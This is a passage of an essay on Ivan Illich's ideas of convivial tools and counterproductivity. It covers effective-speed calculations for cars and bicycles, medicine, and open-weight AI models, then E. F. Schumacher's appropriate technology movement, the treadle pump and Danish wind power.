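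The noticeboard opened in the year Illich's book came out, so the book may not have shaped it. Illich clearly influenced the terminal that Felsenstein designed next. Dig Archive's *The Tom Swift Terminal* reprints an account of the design. The terminal's manual included a long section on convivial tools and the argument that a device becomes less useful to society as it becomes more complex. Felsenstein wanted a new terminal because Community Memory's existing one cost $1,500. He sold the plans to hobbyists, but by 1975 nobody had built one. Then a new company asked him to adapt the design for the Altair, a computer sold as a kit, and the prototype was ready in under three months.

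*Lee Felsenstein* (Fisher, Felsenstein and colleagues, 2025) is an online discussion of Felsenstein's memoir in which he described the Homebrew Computer Club, a hobbyist group he chaired. Members copied programs for one another, including a Microsoft product they had not paid for, and founded 37 companies, Apple among them. He thought they had succeeded in taking the mystery out of computers, because ordinary users learned IBM's machines in great detail and taught others. But most people bought computers as consumer goods and used them alone, Microsoft came to dominate the market, and the amount of addictive use shocked him.

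In the opening days of the same discussion, Felsenstein explained why a better network had not replaced this one (Axon, Fisher and Coate, *Lee Felsenstein*, 2025). He said engineers could build a system in which no single voice reaches everybody, and its users could own it and pay small fees. It would be a political success but a failure by the usual economic rules, because it would earn little from advertising. His opinion is informed, but he had an interest in the matter, since he was designing a fourth version of Community Memory at the time. His explanation does fit what happened, as access to computers spread everywhere while the companies that could gather the largest audiences gained control of the networks.

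Free software went further in letting people change their tools. From 1983 the programmer Richard Stallman campaigned for licences that let anyone run, study, alter and share a program. Programs under such licences now run most web servers and, through Android, most smartphones. But a company can run free programs on its own servers, and its customers usually get no right to see or change what it does with them. Phone owners have little more control if the manufacturer locks the device. Felsenstein doubted that large companies could ever take over open-source software, because he thought they were too competitive to form a consortium, but they can limit users' control in these ways without one.

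Illich complained in 1973 that people could no longer repair a modern car with pliers and a screwdriver. New York and California have since passed laws requiring electronics manufacturers to supply parts, tools and manuals. European Union countries had until July 2026 to apply a directive on the repair of household goods. Campaigners won these rules through legislatures, as Illich had recommended. The laws help owners understand and keep what they have bought, but manufacturers still decide what to build.

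### AI models that people run themselves

Most people use language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to write replies, through a company's servers. The company can record what they ask, change the model or withdraw it. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI did it in August 2025 with two models, the smaller of which could run on a good laptop.

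These models do well on access. The user needs no certificate, can ask anything in private, and can keep a copy that nobody can take away. But the full R1 needs several hundred gigabytes of memory, so most households can run only smaller and weaker models.

A hobbyist in 1975 could trace every connection in a computer kit, but nobody, including the developer, can tell why an AI model gave a particular answer by reading its billions of weights. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models as well as the weights. This helps researchers, but no user could read through all the data.

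Users can change the tool only to a degree. An amateur with one graphics card can retrain a small model on a few thousand examples and get noticeably different behaviour. Hardly anyone outside a large organisation can build a strong model from scratch, so users depend on companies continuing to release theirs for free.

Illich wanted tools that no authority could take from their users, but he also wanted the public to be able to exclude tools that proved destructive. These aims conflict for downloadable AI models. A government can make a company shut down a service, but it cannot recall a model from thousands of private computers, including those of people who have removed its safeguards. The public would therefore have to agree on any limits before release, when it knows least about the harm.

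A private copy may not be convivial in use either. Illich asked for tools to work *with* rather than tools that "work" for people. Someone who uses a model to find the weak points in their own letter is working with it, but someone who lets it write all their letters will probably lose some of the skill, wherever the model runs. *Postscript Tools for Conviviality Argument Insight Influence Three Decades Later* (2022) reports that Jean Robert, a close friend of Illich's, thought Illich moved in his later work from "convivial tools" to the word "System" to describe what comes after the age of instruments. People can put a tool aside, but this gets harder when everyone around them has arranged their work assuming they will use it.

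If employers come to expect reports as fast as a model can write them, a worker can still escape a particular company's service by switching to a downloaded model, much as a driver can switch from Ford to Chevrolet. But a worker who would rather write the reports unaided will struggle to keep up, just as a pedestrian struggles to get around Los Angeles.

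## Counterproductivity: when more of a tool defeats its purpose

Illich argued that past a certain size, further growth of a tool or institution reduces the good that people set it up to supply. He called this counterproductivity. People might put up with a radical monopoly if the product that crowds out the alternatives did its job well, but on Illich's account it stops doing so once it grows too large.

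### Medicine after 1913 and after 1955

Illich's main example was medicine. He dated its first watershed to about 1913, when a patient with one of the standard diseases began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. By then doctors could kill the microbe that causes syphilis, and within ten years they could give diabetics insulin. Many of the most useful things were cheap and simple, such as clean water, aspirin and soap. He thought sanitation and changes in farming had done more than doctors to lower death rates.

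Illich put the second watershed in the mid-1950s. Drug-resistant microbes were spreading by then, and X-rays during pregnancy had harmed children. Hospitals spent huge sums to keep very sick people alive on machines for a few more months. Professionals took over the care of the sick and dying from relatives, and demand then grew faster than hospitals could meet it. He said his argument did not depend on the exact years.

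Illich wrote that medicine approached its second watershed when the benefit of further growth began to shrink, and passed it when more medicine came to mean more suffering for larger numbers of people. He claimed that beyond this point, each further expansion of the institution does more harm than good.

Counterproductivity is a much stronger claim than diminishing returns. Suppose a town spends a million dollars on clean water and vaccines and gains a thousand years of life. A second million, spent on a hospital, adds a hundred years, and a third, spent on a scanner, adds ten. Returns fall steeply, but the town still gains each time. It passes the second watershed only when the next million does more harm than good, perhaps because surgeons start operating on people who would have stayed well. C4SS's *The Thought of Ivan Illich*, an essay from an anarchist think tank, conflates the two ideas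 by describing the second watershed as the point where returns are either modest or negative.

A town slightly past the watershed is still far better off with its hospital than without one. It has a reason to stop or partly reverse the hospital's growth, but not to close it. Illich does not always keep to this distinction, as when he calls professional medicine a major threat to health.

In *Medical Nemesis* (1976), Illich also distinguished counterproductivity from external costs, which are the harm that one person's use of a tool does to others. If a driver's exhaust makes a neighbour ill, a fuel tax could in principle pay for the treatment. Traffic is counterproductive when driving takes away the mobility that people bought cars for.

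### Five miles an hour

Illich (1973), in *Energy and Equity*, tried to show with a single calculation that cars had become counterproductive. The typical American man, he wrote, spent more than 1,600 hours a year sitting in his car, parking it, searching for it, and working to pay for it and its petrol, insurance, taxes and tickets. For all that time, the man travelled 7,500 miles, or less than five miles an hour.

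Illich gave no source or calculation for his figure of 1,600 hours a year, and it is hard to believe. At an average of 25 mph, driving 7,500 miles takes 300 hours. Even with another 200 hours for parking, traffic jams and repairs, the driver would have to work 1,100 hours to pay for the car, more than half of an ordinary working year. Some low-income drivers may have been in that position, but the typical driver was not.

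The method is more useful than the number. Each mile costs a traveller the time it takes to cover plus the time it takes to earn the money for it:

hours per mile = 1/v + c/w

Effective speed is 1/(1/v + c/w), where v is the speed in miles an hour, c is the cost of a mile and w is the hourly wage.

In an illustrative case, a car averages 30 mph and costs 70 cents a mile, and its driver earns $20 an hour. Each mile takes 0.033 hours to drive and another 0.035 hours of work to pay for, so the car's effective speed is 14.6 mph. For the same person, a bicycle that averages 10 mph and costs 5 cents a mile has an effective speed of 9.8 mph. The car saves a fifteenth of an hour per mile but costs 65 cents more, so it is effectively faster only for someone who earns more than $9.75 an hour. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, the bicycle's effective speed is 9.4 mph and the car's is 7.7 mph.

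Illich's friend Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French engineer and philosopher, did the calculation with French data for 1967. Héran's *About the effective speed of transport modes* reprints Dupuy's results, in kilometres an hour.

| Vehicle | Paris executive | Employee in a mid-sized town | Skilled worker in a mid-sized town | Farm worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 14 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Economy car | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
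| Average car | 14 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Luxury car | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Only the executive did as well in any car as on a bicycle. Illich's five miles an hour is about eight kilometres an hour, which was realistic for a French skilled worker with an average car but not for a typical American, who was much richer.

Dupuy saw the main weaknesses himself. People can't easily exchange an hour of driving for an hour of work, because someone who sells his car usually can't leave work earlier as a result. An hour at work also differs from an hour in traffic, because work gives people a role in society. Héran replies that transport planners make much the same exchange when they convert travel time into money to forecast how people will travel. Experts who do this are poorly placed to dismiss Illich's method.

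Wages have changed more since 1967 than the speed or cost of driving. Héran estimates that by 2012 French cars were about 30 per cent faster on average and cost 30 per cent more per kilometre, while real hourly pay had risen by 150 per cent. The effective speed of driving rose from 14.4 to 22.6 km/h, and that of cycling only from 12.2 to 13. Most of the gain in driving came from higher pay, because the 2012 wage with the speeds and costs of 1967 already gives about 21 km/h. Héran's averages put the car slightly ahead of the bicycle even in 1967, although he says elsewhere in the paper that it was behind. The starting point is therefore shaky, but the direction of change is clear enough.

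Héran thinks the bicycle still beats the car in towns. Crozet's *Économie de la vitesse* (2017) gives the example of a driver on the French minimum wage who averages 20 km/h in Paris and whose effective speed is 13.3 km/h, no better than a cyclist's. Two people sharing a car between cities at 50 km/h have an effective speed of about 30 km/h. The Australian researcher Paul Tranter, whose 2004 figures Héran also reprints, found effective speeds of 18.1 km/h for both an average car and a bicycle, 23.1 for a small car and 12.8 for a large off-roader.

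### Distances that vehicles create

None of this produces a threshold. If the wage and the cost per mile are fixed, driving faster reduces driving time without changing working time, so effective speed always rises. The gains shrink as effective speed approaches a ceiling of w/c, or 28.6 mph in the example, but this is diminishing returns, not counterproductivity. Illich nevertheless put the threshold at about 15 mph.

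Effective speed can fall only if something else, such as the cost per mile, gets worse as vehicles go faster. Suppose a mile costs 40 cents plus another cent for every mile an hour of speed. The driver earning $20 an hour then has the highest effective speed at about 45 mph, and a lower one at 80 mph than at 30.

| Speed (mph) | Effective speed if a mile always costs 70 cents | Effective speed if cost rises with speed |
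|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 45 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| 60 | 19.4 | 15.0 |
| 80 | 21.1 | 13.8 |

Concorde is a real example of this. Crozet calculates that in 2001 a return Concorde flight between Paris and New York cost nearly 12,000 euros, or 2,000 hours' pay at the minimum wage. The effective speed for someone on that wage was about 6 km/h, compared with 104 km/h on an ordinary jet. Someone earning twenty times as much would still have reached only 113 km/h on Concorde, against 600 km/h on an ordinary jet.

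Illich relied more on the other possibility, that distances grow as travel gets faster, as in his account of Los Angeles. The formula works per mile, so it cannot show this. Suppose a woman on $20 an hour lives three miles from work. Including the time she works to pay for it, the journey takes her 18 minutes by bicycle and 12 by car. If employers then move out along the new roads and her job ends up more than four and a half miles away, driving takes her longer than cycling used to. Her neighbour who still cycles loses more time, because his journey now takes about 28 minutes.

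The evidence on distance partly supports Illich. Crozet reports that Americans travelled about 4 kilometres a day in 1880 and nearly 80 at the end of the twentieth century. Yet people seem to have spent roughly the same time travelling at both dates, around an hour a day on average, a regularity that the transport researcher Yacov Zahavi described in the 1970s. Households also spent a fairly constant share of their budgets on travel. People seem to have used nearly all the extra speed to go further.

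Illich had predicted a worse outcome, in which the time a society spends on travel would grow with the speed of its fastest public transport. If Zahavi was right, that time stayed constant. Crozet interprets the whole record as showing diminishing returns to speed, which seems correct if we consider only time.

The value of the extra distance is harder to judge. A wider area offers more jobs, shops and friends to choose from, which economists usually count as a benefit, but a long trip to a supermarket is no more useful than a short one. Héran points out that people in city centres travel more slowly than people in the suburbs but can reach more destinations in a given time, because more of what they want is close by.

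Official plans for new roads still include estimates of the time drivers will save. In the opinion piece *On ne peut plus valoriser les transports en s'appuyant sur des théories*, the French urban planner Munch (2024) calls this a conjuring trick that observation contradicts. American evidence supports him on city roads. The economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found in 2011 that traffic on urban interstate highways grows almost in proportion to the length of road, so building more does little to relieve congestion. Drivers may still benefit from reaching places they could not reach before, even though they do not save the promised time.

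Illich's case is strongest for people without a car. He argued that beyond a certain speed, nobody can save time without making someone else lose it. This claim is too strong for an empty country road, but it holds for a cyclist whose workplace has moved farther away. National averages hide this loss because more people gain time than lose it.

### Medicine since 1973

C4SS quotes Illich's claim that medical prices had risen by 330 per cent in twenty years, while prices in general rose by 74 per cent and the life expectancy of adult American men declined. Life expectancy at birth for American men rose by only about half a year during the 1960s.

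Life expectancy then began to climb. An American man of 65 could expect about 13 more years of life in 1970 and about 18 in 2023. The age-adjusted death rate from heart disease fell by about two thirds over roughly the same years. In 1973 about 18 of every thousand American babies died before their first birthday, and now fewer than 6 do.

Earl Ford and colleagues estimated in 2007 that medical treatment accounted for only about 47 per cent of the fall in American deaths from coronary disease between 1980 and 2000. Changes such as less smoking and lower blood pressure accounted for about 44 per cent, though drugs brought about some of those changes too. Even half of so large a fall added many years of life. Judged by survival, then, Illich's claim that medicine as a whole passed its second watershed in the 1950s is wrong.

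Parts of medicine have passed the point where more of a tool defeats its purpose. In the 1980s American doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because irregular beats often come before sudden death. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

Clinics across South Korea began to offer cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid gland along with other cancer tests. By 2011 doctors were finding thyroid cancer fifteen times as often as in 1993, but deaths from it hardly changed. Most of the patients had surgery, which usually meant taking hormones for life and sometimes damaged the voice. Nearly all of these people would have been better off without the scan. After several doctors publicised the problem in 2014, the number of operations fell by about a third within a year.

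The evidence on total health spending mostly shows that spending more brings little or no improvement in health. In the RAND experiment, which ran from 1974 to 1982, researchers randomly assigned American families to insurance plans. Families who had to pay a large part of their bills used roughly 30 per cent less care than families who got it free, and on average their health was no worse, though some poorer people with high blood pressure had worse health. The United States now spends nearly 18 per cent of its national income on health, against about 7 per cent in 1973, yet people in comparable countries that spend much less live about four years longer on average. Guns, road deaths and diet explain some of the gap.

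Reason's *Political Nemesis*, a review of *Medical Nemesis* by someone in the medical profession, called the book's analysis ingenious but wrong. Teagarden (2017), in *Limits to Medicine*, thought Illich could have written the same critique forty years later. Both judgments are defensible. Illich's warning about needless treatment has held up well, and many doctors now share it, but he tied it to a claim about medicine in general that death rates do not support.

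### Who can find the threshold?

Illich's reply to all of these figures was that death rates and hours measure only part of what an institution does. He wrote that society has no quantitative standard for adding up the loneliness, prolonged suffering and illusions that medical treatment produces. But if nobody can add up the harm, nobody can calculate whether it exceeds the benefit, so the second watershed becomes a matter of judgment. Any threshold for handing work over to AI will have the same problem.

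The problem is smaller where the gain and the loss are of the same kind. A researcher can subtract hours lost from hours saved, or deaths caused from deaths prevented, without a common unit for loneliness and money. The heart drugs failed a test of this sort. Illich's claims about medicine are harder to test this way, even though *Medical Nemesis* defines counterproductivity as an institution taking away the very thing it should provide. He understood health to include people's ability to cope with pain and look after one another, and he said that only political judgment could weigh such things against the output of hospitals. Someone who defines health as survival will get a different answer from the same facts.

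He therefore expected researchers to find only the rough range in which a tool becomes destructive, and his own range was wide. He put the threshold for traffic at 15 mph in one place and at four to six times walking speed in another, and he was happy to imagine a world transport system with a top speed of 25 mph. He acknowledged that people would have to choose the final number rather than deduce it.

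This is reasonable up to a point, since communities choose other limits in the same way, but a community may choose the motorway. Illich thought that habitual passengers had lost the power to imagine any other life, so he could explain every vote that went against him. He may have been right about some of those voters, but a community is not really deciding if its vote counts only when it favours limits.

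### Speed limits and other caps

Governments often limit speed, but rarely for Illich's reasons. The United States imposed a national limit of 55 mph in 1974 to save oil, and Congress abolished it in 1995, long after the shortage had passed. France lowered the limit on most two-way country roads from 90 to 80 km/h in 2018 to reduce deaths. Protesters wrecked large numbers of speed cameras, and from 2020 many departments went back to 90. According to Héran, the economist Laurent Carnis had earlier estimated the best speed for such roads at about 84 km/h, after weighing drivers' time against fuel, crashes and pollution.

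Speed limits in towns have come much closer to Illich's number. Wales made 20 mph the normal limit on built-up streets in 2023, and Paris, Amsterdam and many other cities have adopted the slightly lower 30 km/h. Safety was again the main reason. Nearly half a million people signed a petition against the Welsh rule, and the government let councils return some roads to 30 mph but kept the rule. Deaths and injuries on the affected kinds of road fell by about a quarter in the first year.

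Under European Union rules, the motor on an ordinary electric bicycle must cut out at 25 km/h (15.5 mph). A bicycle whose motor keeps assisting above that speed counts as a moped and needs a number plate and insurance. Regulators drew this line to separate bicycles from motor vehicles, and apparently by coincidence they put it almost exactly where Illich had. He had said that small motors could help people who found cycling too hard, as long as they did not push anyone else off the road.

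To hold down costs, the US Congress pressed the states in 1974 to make hospitals prove a need before they added beds or expensive machines. Most studies found little effect on total spending, and existing hospitals used the hearings to keep competitors out. Congress dropped the requirement in the 1980s, but many states still have such laws. These laws are a fair example of what Illich feared would happen when experts set the limits.

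Stockholm came closest to acting on counterproductivity itself, since the complaint there was that too many cars were making driving slow. In 2006 the city tried out a charge on cars entering or leaving the centre, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. That autumn, having seen the result, residents narrowly voted to keep the charge, though most voters in the surrounding towns that held their own ballots opposed it. The charge is still in force. But it limits traffic by price, so people with money can keep driving as before. Illich had objected to more expensive petrol on the same ground because, although it reduced air pollution, it made each mile more of a privilege.

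## Appropriate technology: equipment fitted to local people and means

Unlike Illich, who asked when a rich society should stop adding to its tools, E. F. Schumacher asked which tools people with hardly any should get first. His colleague George McRobie, in recollections reprinted by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, wrote that India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, read Schumacher's essay "Buddhist Economics" and in 1962 asked Schumacher to advise on rural development. Schumacher then developed what he called intermediate technology, which later became known as appropriate technology.

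Schumacher accepted large machines but objected to installing them where few people could afford them or keep them running. Leonard (2022) describes what Schumacher called his "double-life" during his twenty years at the National Coal Board. While he promoted small equipment abroad, he was helping to mechanise the mines at home, because only heavy cutting machinery could spare miners the brutal labour.

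### What a workplace costs

*Small is Beautiful* (Schumacher, 1973) described most poor countries as having two economies. A modern sector in a few big cities resembled the economy of a rich country. The other 80 or 90 per cent of people usually lived in villages and small towns, where work was scarce and getting scarcer. City factories undersold village craftsmen, who then moved to the city and found no work there either.

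He measured the level of a technology by what it cost to equip one workplace, using symbolic prices. He called a poor country's traditional equipment a £1 technology and a rich country's equipment a £1,000 technology. He wanted a £100 technology in between. For a farmer, the three might be a hoe, an ox-drawn plough and a tractor.

A million pounds buys 10,000 workplaces at £100 each, or 1,000 at £1,000. Schumacher put the actual cost of a workplace in modern industry at about £2,000, so the million would equip only 500 people.

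The cost of equipment also determines who can become an owner. Schumacher estimated that in rich countries the capital behind an average job was worth about one year of the worker's income, so someone who saved a month's pay every year could buy his own workplace in twelve years. If the equipment cost ten years' income, he would need 120 years. Villagers cannot copy a factory that costs so much relative to their income, and Schumacher thought that a nearby factory harmed them because they gave up their previous work.

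He concluded that new workplaces should be located where people already live and be cheap enough to create in large numbers without heavy imports. They should require only simple skills, in buying and selling as well as in production, and mostly use local materials to make things for local customers.

### Kaldor's objection

The Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor thought appropriate technology would waste capital. Carson's *E. F. Schumacher vs. Liberal Technocrats on Third World Development* quotes the exchange. Kaldor said research had shown that the most modern machinery produced much more output per unit of capital than simpler machinery that employed more people. Since a poor country has only so much capital, he argued, spreading it thinly would make the country poorer. He suggested that ten times as much capital per worker might yield twenty times as much output.

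The figures in this table are invented, but they follow Kaldor's ratio.

| How the country spends £1 million | Workers | Yearly output per worker | Total yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 equipment, always in use | 1,000 | £500 | £500,000 |
| £1,000 equipment, in use 40 per cent of the time | 1,000 | £200 | £200,000 |
| £100 equipment | 10,000 | £25 | £250,000 |

If Kaldor's ratio holds and the machines run all the time, the modern factory produces twice as much. Schumacher replied that the machines would often be idle. He had seen expensive equipment standing unused on rural industrial estates for lack of spare parts, transport, raw materials or customers. He also denied that Kaldor's ratio was a law. Firms usually buy machines to save labour, and a machine that replaces ten workers may produce no more than they did.

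His main reply was that capital is not a fixed amount in a country where many people have no work. An unemployed man eats but produces nothing. With a shovel, he can dig an irrigation channel, which is capital. However, a worker who produces £25 a year and has to live on it can save nothing, whereas a factory owner may reinvest a large part of his profits. The modern factory could therefore be the better choice after twenty years, even if it employed fewer people at the start.

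The record since then supports each of them in part. South Korea is a strong counterexample to Schumacher's belief that modern industry could never absorb the villages. About 60 per cent of its workers were in farming and fishing in the early 1960s, and only about 20 per cent by the end of the 1980s. But its first export factories made clothes, wigs and plywood with many workers and fairly cheap equipment. China's township and village enterprises came closer to his conditions, although the Chinese were not following him. Employment in these rural firms rose from about 28 million in 1978 to 135 million in 1996, and many of the jobs were near farmers' homes. Tens of millions of villagers have since left for factories on the coast. Cheap workplaces seem to be a good first step, as the word "intermediate" more or less implies, but they have not been a permanent alternative to modern industry.

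### Appropriate to what?

The word "appropriate" is only useful once someone explains what the equipment should suit. Winner (1986), in *Building the Better Mousetrap*, a chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor*, thought the answer was clear enough in a poor country. In a village with water a few metres down, a blacksmith and very little cash, for example, a suitable pump is one that works at that depth, that the blacksmith can repair and that a farmer can pay for out of one crop.

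People in the same village can have conflicting interests, however. Willoughby (1990), in *Technology Choice*, cites research by A. K. N. Reddy and colleagues in India on digesters, tanks in which cattle dung gives off gas for cooking. Where a few landlords owned most of the land, small digesters widened the gap between them and the poor. This was probably because only better-off families had enough cattle to fill one, and cattle owners now had a reason to keep the dung that poor families used to collect free as fuel. Reddy's group thought that a larger digester, run by poor families as a co-operative, would help them most.

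Willoughby therefore left size out of his definition. He called a technology appropriate if it had been fitted to the people, political arrangements and natural conditions of a particular place and time. This is a better definition than a list of small devices, but it makes an engineer's job much harder, because the engineer also has to learn local facts such as who owns the cattle.

Winner thought that in rich countries there was no ready answer to the question of what technology should be appropriate to. The equipment already suited the society, as a car suits a suburb, and the reformers objected to the society itself. They had to say which other norms the equipment should suit, then persuade people who were fairly comfortable with the existing norms to change.

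Robin Clarke, a British advocate, listed thirty-five features of "soft technology" and said they formed a coherent system. They included low pollution, craft production, democratic politics and compatibility with local culture. Winner pointed out that these features often conflict. Wood stoves suit a decentralised life, but in some places they produced heavy pollution. Some of the worst sweatshops in history used plenty of labour and little machinery, and small towns can be the least tolerant of anything unusual.

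The American physicist Amory Lovins avoided the dispute about norms by arguing that small-scale renewable energy was cheaper as well as better for society. Winner credited him with saying that the social effects mattered most, but asked what Lovins would have done if it had been more expensive. The question became practical when oil fell from about $35 a barrel in 1981 to less than $15 in 1986, and households that wanted a solar heater only to save money no longer had much reason to buy one.

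### Pumps, ploughs and water tanks

Schumacher and several colleagues founded the Intermediate Technology Development Group in London in 1966. He believed that many countries already had suitable equipment but that the people using it did not know of one another, so the group collected and published existing designs as well as developing its own. Winner mentions a design for an egg-carton factory that one person could run. By the early 1980s the World Bank and several United Nations agencies had set up appropriate technology departments. The group still operates, now as Practical Action.

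Few of the movement's designs spread far. Polak (2010), in *The Death of Appropriate Technology I*, knew of only a handful that had reached more than 10,000 of the people who needed them. This is one man's estimate, and his history is careless, since he says that *Small is Beautiful* inspired Nehru, who died nine years before it came out. But Polak had spent decades selling equipment to poor farmers, and he had one clear success to compare with the failures.

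The success was the treadle pump, which a farmer works by stepping up and down on two poles to lift water from a shallow well. Gunnar Barnes, a Norwegian engineer with a church aid programme in Bangladesh, designed it around 1980. International Development Enterprises, the non-profit Polak founded, then signed up small workshops to make the pump and village dealers to sell it, trained people to drill the wells, and paid for a feature film to advertise it. Polak reports that the pump cost $25 including the well and that more than 2.5 million were sold. A study for the International Water Management Institute in 2000 estimated that the pump typically raised a family's income by about $100 a year, enough to recover the price within months.

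The treadle pump met nearly all of Schumacher's conditions. Many Bangladeshi farmers later moved on to small Chinese diesel pumps, which water more land and spare them hours of treading. This does not count against the treadle pump if its purpose was to give families who had nothing a start.

The failure was a tool carrier, a wheeled frame that could serve as a plough, a cultivator or a cart. Polak once sat on a plane next to a young engineer who was designing one for African farmers. When Polak asked what it would cost, the engineer had no idea. Polak says he knew at once that the project would fail. According to him, such carriers cost far more than small farmers could pay, relied on donors' subsidies and wasted millions of dollars.

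In his 1988 book *Perfected yet Rejected*, Paul Starkey found that price was only one reason these programmes failed. Manufacturers had made over 10,000 carriers in more than 45 designs, but hardly any farmers had used one as a multi-purpose tool for several years. Most owners had abandoned them or kept them as carts. The carriers were expensive, heavy, awkward to turn and tedious to convert from one job to another, and they did each job worse than a simple plough or cart. They had worked well when engineers tested them on research stations, but even a cheaper version would have been a nuisance in a small field.

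South America had no single product like the pump. *Technology for Autonomy and Resistance* (Fressoli and Arond, 2015) traces the movement there to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when several countries were under military rule and a debt crisis was beginning. Activists, development workers and some scientists set up centres in Chile, Argentina, Uruguay and elsewhere. They liked the idea of depending less on foreign technology, but many scientists and officials suspected that it meant second-class development for the poor. Funding was always short and shrank further as interest faded abroad. Many centres closed, and some of their archives are lost.

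Fressoli and Arond argue that the movement's methods outlived it. They see its influence in agroecology, which relies on ecological processes more than on bought chemicals, and in Brazil's Social Technology Movement, whose best-known product is a rainwater tank. From 2003 a network of community organisations helped families in Brazil's dry north-east build concrete tanks that hold 16,000 litres, enough for a family to drink and cook with through the dry season. Local people trained as masons to build them, and the federal government paid for most of the work. More than a million households now have a tank.

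In 2011 the government began buying ready-made plastic tanks to speed up the programme, and thousands of people protested in the city of Petrolina. A family could get the same amount of water from either kind of tank, but the plastic ones came without the training, building jobs and village meetings, which the protesters thought mattered about as much as the water.

### The movement in rich countries

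In Winner's account, the American movement grew out of political disappointment. By around 1969, the police had broken up protests, activists were on trial, and many people were tired of meetings. Some of them turned to roof gardens, solar collectors and windmills. Their handbook was *The Whole Earth Catalog*, which listed places to buy things like a good cider press and contained little about politics.

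The New Alchemy Institute on Cape Cod was the most scientific of the American groups. Its co-founder John Todd said its members were young biologists who had grown tired of conferences where experts predicted environmental disasters and did nothing to prevent them. They experimented with fish ponds, food crops and solar and wind devices, and their journal printed tables of data alongside poems. The institute closed in 1991, but Todd went on to design sewage treatment systems that use living plants.

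The Farallones Institute in northern California ran a house in Berkeley whose residents grew food, recycled their waste and heated water with the sun. One of its founders, the architect Sim Van der Ryn, headed the state Office of Appropriate Technology that Governor Jerry Brown created. Brown's Republican successor abolished the office as soon as he took over in 1983.

Congress set up the National Center for Appropriate Technology in Butte, Montana, at the urging of Senator Mike Mansfield. The federal anti-poverty agency gave it $3 million in 1977, but that agency was gone by the end of 1981. Winner, writing a few years later, found few accomplishments to credit to the Center. The Center survived and now runs a national advice service on sustainable farming.

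Winner thought few of the American devices worked very well. Visitors to a demonstration site would typically hear that the windmill was under repair and that the solar collector should be ready next week. The groups rarely had the time or money to test a design, correct its faults and put it into production.

He also criticised their idea of how society changes. They assumed that people would copy a good solar house once they had seen one, and they had no plan for dealing with utilities or oil companies that had reasons to resist. In 1978 he visited the New Earth Exposition in Boston, where at least a dozen firms were selling wood stoves and others offered hot tubs, jogging shoes and herbal cosmetics. Apart from a few environmental campaigns, hardly any political groups had booths there. He decided that most of the visitors wanted relief from stressful jobs.

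The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which carried out studies for Congress, published a more favourable assessment in January 1981, the month Ronald Reagan became president. *An Assessment of Technology for Local Development* examined a wide range of local projects and concluded that neither big nor small technologies were consistently better, and that existing federal programmes had been fairly effective.

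The projects varied widely. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, volunteers ran a 5,000-square-foot solar greenhouse. It gave students job training, young offenders a place to do alternative service and elderly people something to do, but it grew little food and could not cover its costs. OTA noted that nobody had studied whether a greenhouse was a cheap way to provide those services. A project in Cedar County, Nebraska, did better. Its organisers taught low-income farmers about proven equipment, mostly solar, shared the costs and let each farmer choose what to build. About half of the resulting projects were simple energy-saving measures, and many neighbours outside the project made similar changes.

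Two New England towns tried to generate electricity from old dams. Voters in Woonsocket, Rhode Island, approved a bond to pay for most of the work, and the project went ahead. Wareham, Massachusetts, insisted on paying for everything with grants and ran into trouble. The Office of Technology Assessment found more generally that grants worked well as seed money, but projects that kept needing them were less successful.

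British activists had a harder time because a state monopoly controlled the electricity system they were trying to influence. Officials judged wind power by how its cost per unit of electricity compared with coal's, and most of the research money went to giant turbines for the national grid. In 1976, shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, an engineering firm that was cutting jobs, proposed that the company make heat pumps, wind turbines and other useful products. Management refused. Some activists also disliked the plan because they wanted small communities to make their own equipment rather than have factories mass-produce it.

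The appropriate technology movement's most effective project in Britain was home insulation. In Durham, members of the campaign group Friends of the Earth used job-creation grants to train unemployed people to insulate pensioners' homes. Groups in other towns copied them, and the government eventually made the work a national programme for people who could not afford to heat their homes. Versions of it continued for decades. The Centre for Alternative Technology, which opened in a disused Welsh slate quarry in the 1970s, still teaches, though it stopped admitting day visitors in 2023.

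### Danish wind power

A similar movement in Denmark helped create a major industry. The 1973 oil crisis hit the country hard because it imported nearly all its fuel, and the government's plans for nuclear power met strong opposition. In the mid-1970s a carpenter, Christian Riisager, built a 22-kilowatt wind turbine and connected it to the public grid. He adapted a 1950s design by Johannes Juul, an engineer at a Danish power company. Firms that made farm trailers, irrigation equipment and road tankers began making turbines as a sideline, and they already knew how to build sturdy machines for farmers.

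The government helped without choosing the design. It opened a test station in 1978, and from 1979 it paid 30 per cent of the price of any turbine that the station approved. Power companies had to let the owners connect to the grid. An owners' association published monthly figures on the output and breakdowns of its members' turbines, so a farmer could see which make to avoid. Families also formed co-operatives to buy a turbine together, and for years the rules allowed only people who lived nearby to buy shares.

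The US government took nearly the opposite approach. It had a small programme for small machines, but most of the money went to NASA and aerospace firms such as Boeing, which built turbines with rotors up to about 100 metres across. Most of these ran for only a few years, and no manufacturer sold them in quantity. The historian Matthias Heymann calculated that between 1975 and 1988 the United States spent about twenty times as much on wind research as Denmark.

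Raghu Garud and Peter Karnøe, who compared the Danish and American wind turbine industries in 2003, thought the Danes succeeded because they improved a modest design in small steps. When a gearbox failed on one of several hundred cheap turbines, its maker could strengthen the next batch. The American engineers tried to build the best possible machine from the start and had only a few prototypes to learn from.

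Tax credits as well as engineering helped Danish firms succeed. In the early 1980s California offered investors generous credits for wind power, and the Danes shipped thousands of turbines there. When the credits ended, several makers went bankrupt, including Vestas, which its owners rebuilt as a smaller company. Vestas is now one of the world's largest turbine makers, and wind supplies more than half of Denmark's electricity.

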